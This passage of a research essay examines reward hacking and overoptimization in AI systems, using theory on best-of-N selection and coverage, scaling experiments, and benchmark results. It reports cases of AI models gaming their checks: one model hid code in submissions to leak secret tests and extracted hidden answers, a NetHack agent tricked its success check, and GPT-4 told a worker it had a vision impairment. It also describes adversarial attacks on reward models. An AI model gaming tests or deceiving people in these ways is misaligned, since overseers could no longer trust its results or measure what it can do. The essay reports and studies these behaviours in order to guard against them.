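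Options near the top of a ranking also tend to be overrated, because an error that raises an option's score makes it more likely to rank there. If 100 plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring plan is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 plans, the average is almost four points. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that with errors of this kind, the overrating of the selected response grows without limit as the number of candidate responses increases.

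The problem would not show up in the learned score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the value model scores the best of n responses above a fresh response from the same system up to n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 100 that limit is 99%, whatever happens to the true reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss of true reward grows with the square root of N. Sriraman and Block are more optimistic about moderate searches. They prove that with a well-chosen N, best-of-N is as good as any method at producing responses that truly beat the starting system's, but they agree that it becomes vulnerable to reward hacking when N is large.

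### Estimating what the generator has not shown

The share of a generator's output that a scenario set has missed can be estimated from the set itself. The missing mass is the probability that the next scenario will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

estimated missing mass = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

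*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) relates this to leaving out one draw at a time. If no other scenario in the set is of the same kind as the one left out, that kind would have been new had the scenario come last. This happens exactly when the kind occurs once, so the share of such scenarios estimates how often the next one will be of a new kind.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 scenarios and ten kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that its next scenario will be of an unseen kind is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If the optimizer chose like the generator, about one choice in 1,000 would be of an unseen kind.

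An optimizer does not choose like the generator, but the density ratio limits how much worse things can get. If the optimizer is never more than C times as likely as the generator to produce any given option, adding up the probabilities of all the unseen options gives

P(optimizer chooses an unseen kind) ≤ C × missing mass

Best-of-N sampling from the generator gives a C of at most N. An option can win only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of this is at most N times its chance of appearing in one draw. The exact formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for best-of-N gives the same limit. In the example, best-of-100 raises the bound from 0.1% to 10%, and best-of-1,000 raises it to 100%, which rules nothing out.

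The exact chance that at least one of the 1,000 draws is of an unseen kind is lower, at 63%. The optimizer's chance of choosing an unseen kind reaches 63% only if the value model ranks the unseen kinds above everything else. If the scores were unrelated to whether people had seen a kind before, the chance would stay near 0.1%. The bound has to allow for the worst case because nobody knows how the value model will score unseen options.

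Reinforcement learning can raise C much faster. With a KL penalty in the objective, the best possible system can favour an option by a factor of up to exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If R = 10 and β = 1, this factor is about 22,000. The bound in the example is below 100% only if R is less than about 6.9β.

Wachi and colleagues also study a selection rule that limits scores to a fixed range and then raises an option's probability in proportion to its score above a threshold, rather than exponentially. Without a safety filter, and with R = 10 and β = 1, their formula gives a C of at most 11, so the bound in the example would be 1.1%. Here β weights a penalty on a different measure of drift, so the two settings are not equally cautious. Quantilizers, another proposal for cautious choice, also cap the density ratio.

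No finite C exists if the optimizer might choose an option that the generator could never produce. If the hospital's assistant never writes a plan that uses the rule about unanswered letters, a larger sample of its plans gives no information about plans that do. In practice, a language model may give almost any text some tiny probability, in which case C is finite but could be too large for the bound to be useful.

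An optimizer may choose options with a high density ratio only occasionally. Sriraman and Block measure this by the probability that the optimizer's choice has a density ratio of at least M. Adding this probability to M times the missing mass gives another bound. If 5% of the optimizer's choices have a density ratio of 100 or more, the bound in the example is 10% + 5% = 15%. But to use this bound, the hospital would need to know how often the optimizer makes such choices.

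### How far to trust the estimate

C also multiplies the sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimator is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n draws. With 10,000 scenarios, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, eight times the estimate in the example. Best-of-100 would increase this to almost 80 percentage points.

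Most sources of scenarios will not be that difficult. If we treat the ten kinds as an ordinary random count, the rough 95% range is 5 to 18. The missing mass would then be between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the bound for best-of-100 would be between 5% and 18%.

Estimating a small missing mass to within, say, a factor of two is harder. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can do this reliably for every possible source, even with unlimited data. Suppose every kind of plan in the hospital's set of 1,000 appears at least twice. The estimate is then zero, and so is the bound calculated from it, whatever the value of C. But if the removal plan was missing from the set, the true missing mass is at least 0.01%, and a search through 60,000 plans finds the removal plan more than 99% of the time.

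The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If every differently worded plan is its own kind, each of the 1,000 plans appears once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If "closes patient records" is one kind, closing fifty old records and closing 9,500 active ones are the same kind, and the removal plan counts as already seen. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* replaces kinds with distance: an option is new if it is farther than some radius r from everything in the sample. The hospital would then have to choose r and a distance measure that separates harmful plans from harmless ones.

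The estimator also assumes independent draws from a single source. ReQueST uses earlier judgements to decide which trajectories to construct next, so its scenarios violate this assumption. They may train the value model better than random scenarios would, but make the missing mass harder to estimate.

Finally, the bound limits how often the optimizer selects a kind of option that the scenarios missed, but not how often it causes harm. The value model might correctly score a new type of clinic that no scenario included, and people can misjudge a kind of option they have seen, as with the misleadingly worded removal plan.

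### Coverage in the theory of learning from preferences

Theorists face the same problem when they try to prove that learning from preferences works. Most of their guarantees assume some form of coverage. The strictest form puts a single cap on the density ratio for every option and every system that training could produce. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this assumption, describes it as standard, and argues that RLHF typically refines a strong starting system instead of teaching it entirely new capabilities. The assumption is reasonable for improving a chatbot's politeness, but it rules out much of the capability gap.

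A uniform cap is questionable even without new capabilities. Sriraman and Block think it is unlikely to hold for language models because the models' responses are now so long. Small changes in the probability of each word multiply. If training makes every word of a 1,000-word plan 1% more likely, the whole plan becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

Other results need less coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how theorists have moved from requiring data that cover every policy, or way of choosing, to requiring data that cover a single good one. The aim is then to do about as well as that policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is possible when learning from a fixed set of comparisons. It also proves lower bounds indicating that some such coverage is necessary.

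An optimizer can choose a bad policy even when the scenarios cover a good one. The hospital's scenarios cover the weekend clinics well, but a plain search for the highest score still chooses the removal plan. The learner also has to be cautious about options that the data do not cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that RLHF that uses new responses from the system in training can work with partial coverage, but only if the learned rewards have an upper limit. Without that limit, the score of one uncovered response could grow until the trained system produces almost nothing else.

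A common compromise is to limit the average density ratio instead of the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines a coverage coefficient this way, averaging over the options that the better policy would choose. Wachi and colleagues prove an inequality for such averages. In the earlier example, where the missing mass is 0.1%, it implies that an optimizer with an average density ratio of 10 chooses an unseen kind at most 9.6% of the time, which is almost as high as the bound for best-of-100. A few options can have very large ratios even when the average is low, so a limit on the average has to be much lower than a limit on the maximum to give the same protection.

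All these conditions compare probabilities, but a value model can sometimes score an option correctly without having seen anything exactly like it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) therefore uses feature coverage, which roughly requires the data to vary in all the features that determine the reward. Under this condition, the gap between the result and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

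This is closer to what went wrong at the hospital, where list length and patients' health always changed together. But the theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the paper warns that ignoring more complicated preferences could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Someone at the hospital would also have to realize that list length and health are separate features.

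Theorists disagree more about how to obtain or describe coverage than about whether it matters. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says it is hard to expect a fixed dataset to provide enough coverage for the most advanced models. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that the usual coverage conditions compare the starting system with some better policy, and asks whether a guarantee is possible without that comparison. A developer cannot easily check such a condition before knowing what the better policy would choose.

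### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Tests can provide information about rare failures even when the model passes all of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than developers can test. Two queries might both produce a refusal in the test, even though a refusal was almost certain for one and only 98% likely for the other. The researchers therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's response shows a specified bad behaviour.

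They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly at high ψ. Extending that line predicts how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. Good-Turing uses only how often each kind appeared, whereas this method also uses near misses.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across their tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well when they varied a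 model's assigned role and personality and asked whether the model would choose actions such as seeking power. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves when it can act freely.

All the forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they study only the effect of more queries. They warn that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for a more capable one.

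For a value model, the method is better suited to an optimizer that draws more options from the same generator than to one that learns to produce different options. It also requires a description of the bad behaviour. The hospital could estimate how often its assistant proposes deleting patients, but only after somebody had thought of that possibility. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment to make them less vulnerable to changes in the queries, but the system would already be in use by then.

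## How exploitation changes as the optimizer becomes more capable

A forecast from a weaker system is useful only if stronger systems fail in similar ways. Researchers can check this by keeping a flawed reward fixed and making the optimizer more capable. In some experiments, larger agents adopted harmful strategies that smaller ones did not. In others, size made little difference, or stronger models hacked their rewards less often.

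### Larger agents and sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how exploitation changes as the optimizer becomes more capable. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for the agents to maximize and evaluated the results with a separate true reward. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

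Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases they also earned less true reward, and in four of those five it fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions, because the agents typically began to behave differently at the same point.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as agents grew |
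|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Abrupt drop |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No drop |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Abrupt drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
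| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Gradual drop |

The clearest example is the traffic case in which average speed replaces commute time. The agent controls cars that enter a highway from a ramp. Small agents merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to brake, so the average speed rises. But the people on the ramp are stuck, so the average commute gets much longer.

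Pan and colleagues did not train a value model on judgements of these agents. Their result suggests that scenarios taken from the small agents would probably have shown cars merging with more or less skill, but never an agent holding its cars back to raise the average speed. A value model trained on those scenarios could have learned to reward speed, much as the hospital's model learned to reward short lists.

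That inference has limits, because stopping a car takes no special ability and a person writing scenarios might have thought of it. This was also the only setup in which Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward, so people comparing many ordinary runs might have noticed that speed was a poor guide. Most of the other pairs of proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation, and agents still exploited several of them, though Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking in pairs with a very high correlation.

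Whether a drop in true reward counts as harm depends on what the true reward contains. In the COVID simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward also included the political backlash from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. In both cases the agents did better at what the proxy measured but lost true reward because of something the proxy omitted.

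In the other four cases, larger agents did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's ordinary score, which players earn partly by destroying enemies. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so their true reward was high too. Greater capability can help even with a flawed proxy if both rewards call for the same skills. However, some agents in this setup found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on.

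Network size is only one kind of capability. Pan and colleagues also tested three others, each in a single simulation, and these correspond roughly to the three parts of the capability gap:

- **Search:** In Riverraid, longer training with the smooth-movement proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with that proxy.
- **Actions:** In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.
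- **Knowledge:** In the COVID simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

The researchers then asked whether a weaker agent could help catch a stronger one. They chose a small or medium-sized agent with acceptable true reward as a trusted reference, and measured how differently it would act from another agent in the situations that agent reached. In the merging task, the trusted network had one hidden layer of four units. A detector based on the average difference ranked a harmful agent above an acceptable one 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another detector, based on how much the difference varied during a run, reached 71% on merging but only 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

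Part of the difficulty may be that a difference from the trusted agent can be good or bad. The larger Riverraid agents also played differently from the small ones and played better.

### Why policy size mattered less for language models

The experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a large model in place of human judges, appears to conflict with these results. Its curves were smooth instead of dropping suddenly, and the size of the optimized system had little effect on how far it exploited the value model.

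The curves describe the true reward gained, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how much early optimization raises the true reward, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the value model and the method. In the best-of-N formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

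The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after looking only at searches with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. In this setting, a developer could have used a small search to predict how a much larger one would go wrong. Pan and colleagues warn that the sudden drops they found would make this kind of extrapolation fail.

The formulas also help explain why the true reward falls. If the value model's errors were independent, well-behaved noise, the true reward would still rise with the proxy, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the value model's training data. They found that β shrank smoothly as the value model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and interpreted this as a steady gain in robustness.

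Later tests do not show that larger value models are reliably safer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of one good answer and one hacked answer. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of hack. These models came from different families, whereas Gao and colleagues' models shared an architecture and training data, so differences in training could be hiding a benefit of size.

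Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the optimizer's size by optimizing two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same value model. The larger one started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. A much larger value model gave similar results. The researchers had expected the larger language model to overoptimize sooner.

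The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues varied size far more, and some of their agents were tiny. Gao and colleagues compared only two systems, one five times as large as the other, and both could already write fluent answers. Their systems also produced text for a value model to score, rather than acting in an environment such as traffic. Gao and colleagues compared their systems at equal KL, whereas Pan and colleagues did not adjust for how far training had moved their agents. This adjustment cannot account for the whole result, because the larger, 6-billion-parameter system had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of training steps.

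One explanation that fits both experiments is that an optimizer's size matters mainly when it lets the optimizer find a strategy, such as holding cars back, that a smaller one would not. Neither experiment tested this directly, but both show that more optimization against a fixed, flawed reward can eventually reduce the true reward. The curves apply only if developers leave the value model unchanged, since retraining it during optimization can delay the decline.

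Greater capacity can even reduce a simple form of exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate value model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true reward.

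Gao and colleagues also caution that their systems were not capable enough to actively manipulate the value model. They expect their formulas may break down for systems that are.

### Measurements on current models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models and in the company's newer models. Reward hacking was much more common on ambiguous problems, but the benchmark had only nine of these, compared with 145 unambiguous ones.

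*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar trend on long programming tasks. It compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests of the same program. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests, and those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did better on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models showed some gap. But a weak model can fail the hidden tests because it cannot build a whole working program, so the gap may shrink mainly because stronger models program better, rather than because they are less prone to exploiting tests.

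The results look different on the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted shortcuts that agents can choose to ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the reward most often (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 least often (20.8%). Five of the seven agents exceeded 50%. Prompting agents to avoid strategies that would make their solutions generalize less well lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The type of shortcut made a much larger difference, with rates of 82.5% on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another.

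These findings are compatible because greater capability can both increase and decrease reward hacking. A stronger model is likely to notice more shortcuts and be better at using them, but it also needs them less often. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested hacked more as the games became harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, found lower hacking rates on harder programming problems and suggests that the hacks had also become harder to carry out. Training can also discourage a model from using shortcuts it can find, which may partly explain the decline in *EvilGenie*.

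*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, therefore does not infer any general effect of scale from such rates. The models differ in training, prompts and architecture as well as size. A comparison within one family avoids some of these problems. On a benchmark for tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a variant trained with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that optimization can encourage exploitation without a larger model, although the evidence covers only one family and one benchmark. In the training runs of *Countdown-Code*, true reward stopped rising or began to fall at about the time models started to cheat.

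Exploitation can also make capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

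The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

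Exploits are a serious problem for measuring how far an optimizer has outgrown a scenario generator. A score that counts every exploit as a failure leaves out some of what the optimizer can do, while a score that counts exploits as successes mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to get around it.

A falling rate of detected cheating is not necessarily reassuring either. METR takes some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that its developers would notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The decline in *EvilGenie* could reflect better training, but the rate alone cannot rule out better concealment.

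Exploitation may also change in kind, whatever happens to its rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that as systems become more capable, they move from exaggerating superficial features, such as length, to skipping the real reasoning in their answers. They then exploit the weaknesses of a particular judge, and eventually alter the tests, tools or records that the judgement depends on. The extraction of hidden source code resembles this last form. But the progression is a hypothesis that organizes known cases, and one old example does not fit it.

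### Surprises that experts recorded

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, includes an experiment published in 2002. Two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal without the components that normally regulate such a circuit. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a high score. The optimizer was very simple, but it could exploit the laboratory around it because its circuits were real objects that the laboratory could affect.

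A more recent case closely fits the capability gap. Researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a difficult computer game set in a dungeon. They used a language model's judgments of progress to reward exploration. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, much more often than the researchers had expected. When they watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so monsters constantly changed appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

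Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. A scenario set drawn from the earlier agents' play would probably not have included a hallucinated Oracle, though anyone shown the trick would have recognized it as cheating.

In a nuclear fusion experiment, the engineers had the relevant knowledge but had not written it into the task. A reinforcement learning system controlled the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma inside a reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists on the project had thought impossible, but partly by using coils intended for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the researchers never to use the strategy again, so they removed those coils from the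 system's available actions and retrained it. A human engineer would have ruled out the strategy without discussion, which may be why nobody thought to forbid it.

Experts do not always recognize an unfamiliar strategy so quickly. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn early to use the third or fourth line in that kind of position. David Silver, one of the program's developers, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since adopted ideas from such programs.

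Unlike the NetHack trick, Move 37 benefited AlphaGo's developers. But if experts had judged the move as one of thousands of scenarios for training a value model, some would probably have marked it as an error because they did not understand it. The value model would then have learned to reject a good option.

Collected anecdotes cannot show how often experts foresee what an optimizer will find. Dharna and colleagues selected cases that had surprised someone, and did not count projects in which a developer closed a loophole before training or nothing unexpected happened. They report that most experienced developers expect reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, but expecting some loophole is much easier than identifying the one that matters.

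Stories can also make a system seem more inventive than it was. Dharna and colleagues revisit a widely reported test in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA. The researchers running the test had suggested hiring someone, and they carried out the model's instructions on the hiring website. The model did come up with its own excuse for needing help, telling the worker it had a vision impairment.

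Researchers could measure foresight by asking experts, before training begins, to list the exploits they expect, and then comparing the lists with what the optimizer does. They would have to include projects that produced no surprises and repeat the exercise as optimizers improved. They should also count predicted exploits that never appeared, because experts can be too pessimistic, as Gao and colleagues were about the effect of a larger policy.

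## What adversarial search by a weaker searcher can find

Experts who list exploits before training begins have to imagine them. Adversarial search instead looks for cases that a model gets wrong by trying many cases and learning from the results. The searcher can be much weaker than the system it examines and still find serious failures, if it can try enough cases and has some way to tell which results are bad.

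### Learning from earlier versions of an agent

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. To be reasonably confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive it at least 100 million miles. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) reduced the amount of testing needed by using earlier versions of an agent, which fail much more often, to learn where the well-trained version fails.

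In one simulation, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In another, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting posture, and a fall counted as a failure. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore need more episodes than training itself to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

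But training had already produced plenty of failures, because the agent was worse early on. For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting situation x, a description θ of the agent at that time, and whether it failed. θ covered how far training had progressed and how much randomness the agent was using to explore. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from x and θ. To test the final agent, the searcher drew a batch of starting situations, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

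The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 in driving and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The median improvement across five agents in each simulation was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including training the predictor.

Rerunning the agent in situations where it had failed during training was less effective than using the predictor. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent it found none. The predictor's ability to generalize mattered because an agent can learn to handle the exact situations it has practised while still failing in similar ones.

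Uesato and colleagues explain the method with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the situation and h(θ) is the general unreliability of the agent. If the earlier agents fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, they provide examples for learning g at 1,000 times the rate. Estimating h badly for the final agent doesn't harm the search, because the error multiplies all the predictions by the same factor and the most dangerous situation still ranks first.

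A failure predictor trained on weaker agents helps only if those agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient otherwise. The traffic agents that stopped their cars on the ramp may be an example of an unrelated failure, since a predictor trained on smaller agents would probably have pointed to situations where merging is difficult.

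Both simulations also came with a definition of failure and a fixed source of starting situations. The searcher had to find where a known kind of failure would occur, which is easier than discovering a new kind.

The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. The tester chooses dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the situation's ordinary probability and q is its probability in the test. Suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, but half the test tracks have one. Hairpin tracks are then 500 times as common in the test as they normally are, so each crash on one counts as 1/500 of a crash.

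This method needed 750 driving episodes to have a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate within a factor of three, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method also helped researchers who had to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The agent chosen using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

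The estimate is less trustworthy if the predictor misses a kind of failure. A crash on a track that the tester almost never picks would get a very large weight, but a short test would probably not include one, so the estimated risk would be too low. Uneven coverage is therefore a problem in the test as well as in the training scenarios.

### Setting two value models against each other

A searcher needs some sign that a value model's high score is wrong, because the error doesn't produce a visible failure such as a crash or a fall. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the score of a second value model. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to write answers that the target value model scores high and the second one scores low. ReQueST also looked for overrated options by searching for high predicted reward, but it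 relied on a person to judge every result.

The adversary's reward for an answer y to a request x is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)  if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C  otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to have the same average and spread. T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same request. The constant C makes every answer that the target scores below T(x) worth less than any answer it scores above T(x). The weight λ is normally greater than 1, which pushes the adversary towards answers that the second model scores very low.

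Suppose the hospital has a second value model that learned to score patients' health. The removal plan gets 9.5 points from the original model and, say, −3 from the second, while the weekend clinics get 4 from both. If both plans pass the threshold and λ = 2, the adversary gets 15.5 points for the removal plan and −4 for the clinics, so it would learn to write removal plans.

If both value models had learned to score the list, each would give the removal plan 9.5. The adversary would then earn −9.5 for that plan, less than it would earn for the clinics, so the search would move away from the shared error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad answers that all the value models overrate. Two models trained on the hospital's comparisons could easily share such an error.

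The first test of Adv-RM used an artificial setting like that of Gao and colleagues, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward. The adversary started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. An attack succeeded if the target gave a higher score to an answer that the true reward ranked lower. Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of the training requests and 100% of the test requests. Ordinary over-optimization, training a system against the target for three times the optimal duration, succeeded only about 8% of the time. Its answers often had odd features, such as too much formatting, but were still fairly good.

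The comparison slightly favours Adv-RM, which had four attempts at each request and kept the answer with the greatest disagreement. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the searcher's objective matters a great deal. An adversary looks specifically for high scores that are probably mistakes, while an ordinary optimizer looks for any high score and may find good answers that earn it. The adversary can therefore find errors that an ordinary optimizer of similar ability would rarely reach, which gives developers a chance to discover them before an optimizer does.

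Adv-RM's success also depended on the choice of objective. On a stricter test, which required the answer to rank very low by true reward, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate fell to 16% with equal weights on the two value models, and to zero without the threshold.

Next, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading value models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary one and asked four people and two language models which was better. The table shows how often these judges rejected the answer that the value model had scored higher.

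| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper summarizes this as a success rate of over 80%, although the human judges put the largest model just below that. They assessed only 50 pairs for each method, so small differences are weak evidence. The 24% figure may be low partly because of a weakness in the judge, since the researchers suspect that adversarial answers can also fool language models acting as judges.

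Each target had a different weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the smallest model worked weakly on others, but attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. A searcher therefore needs access to the value model that developers will use, since testing a similar one could miss its weaknesses.

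These are crude mistakes that almost anyone would recognize. The harmful options were missing from the scenarios rather than misjudged by people. An 8-billion-parameter model could supply the missing options, even for a value model more than 40 times its size.

### When disagreement is a warning

ReQueST used disagreement between value models to select scenarios. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement indicates a bad answer only when it is large. Among ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and true reward was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. Among the adversary's answers, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70.

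This limits the common precaution of subtracting a penalty for disagreement while optimizing. The penalty may help against extreme answers, but among ordinary answers it adds noise and could steer the system away from some good ones. Bukharin and colleagues instead use large disagreement to collect bad examples.

The method keeps an answer only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above normal. Each answer it keeps becomes the rejected answer in a training pair, and an ordinary answer with an above-average score becomes the preferred one. The method takes little human time because nobody has to check the labels.

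It also means that the second value model's scores determine the labels. If that model underrates an unusual but good answer, as some experts did with AlphaGo's move 37, Adv-RM will train the target to reject it. The human results suggest this was uncommon in the experiments, but people would need to check a sample of the labels in any area where good options can look strange.

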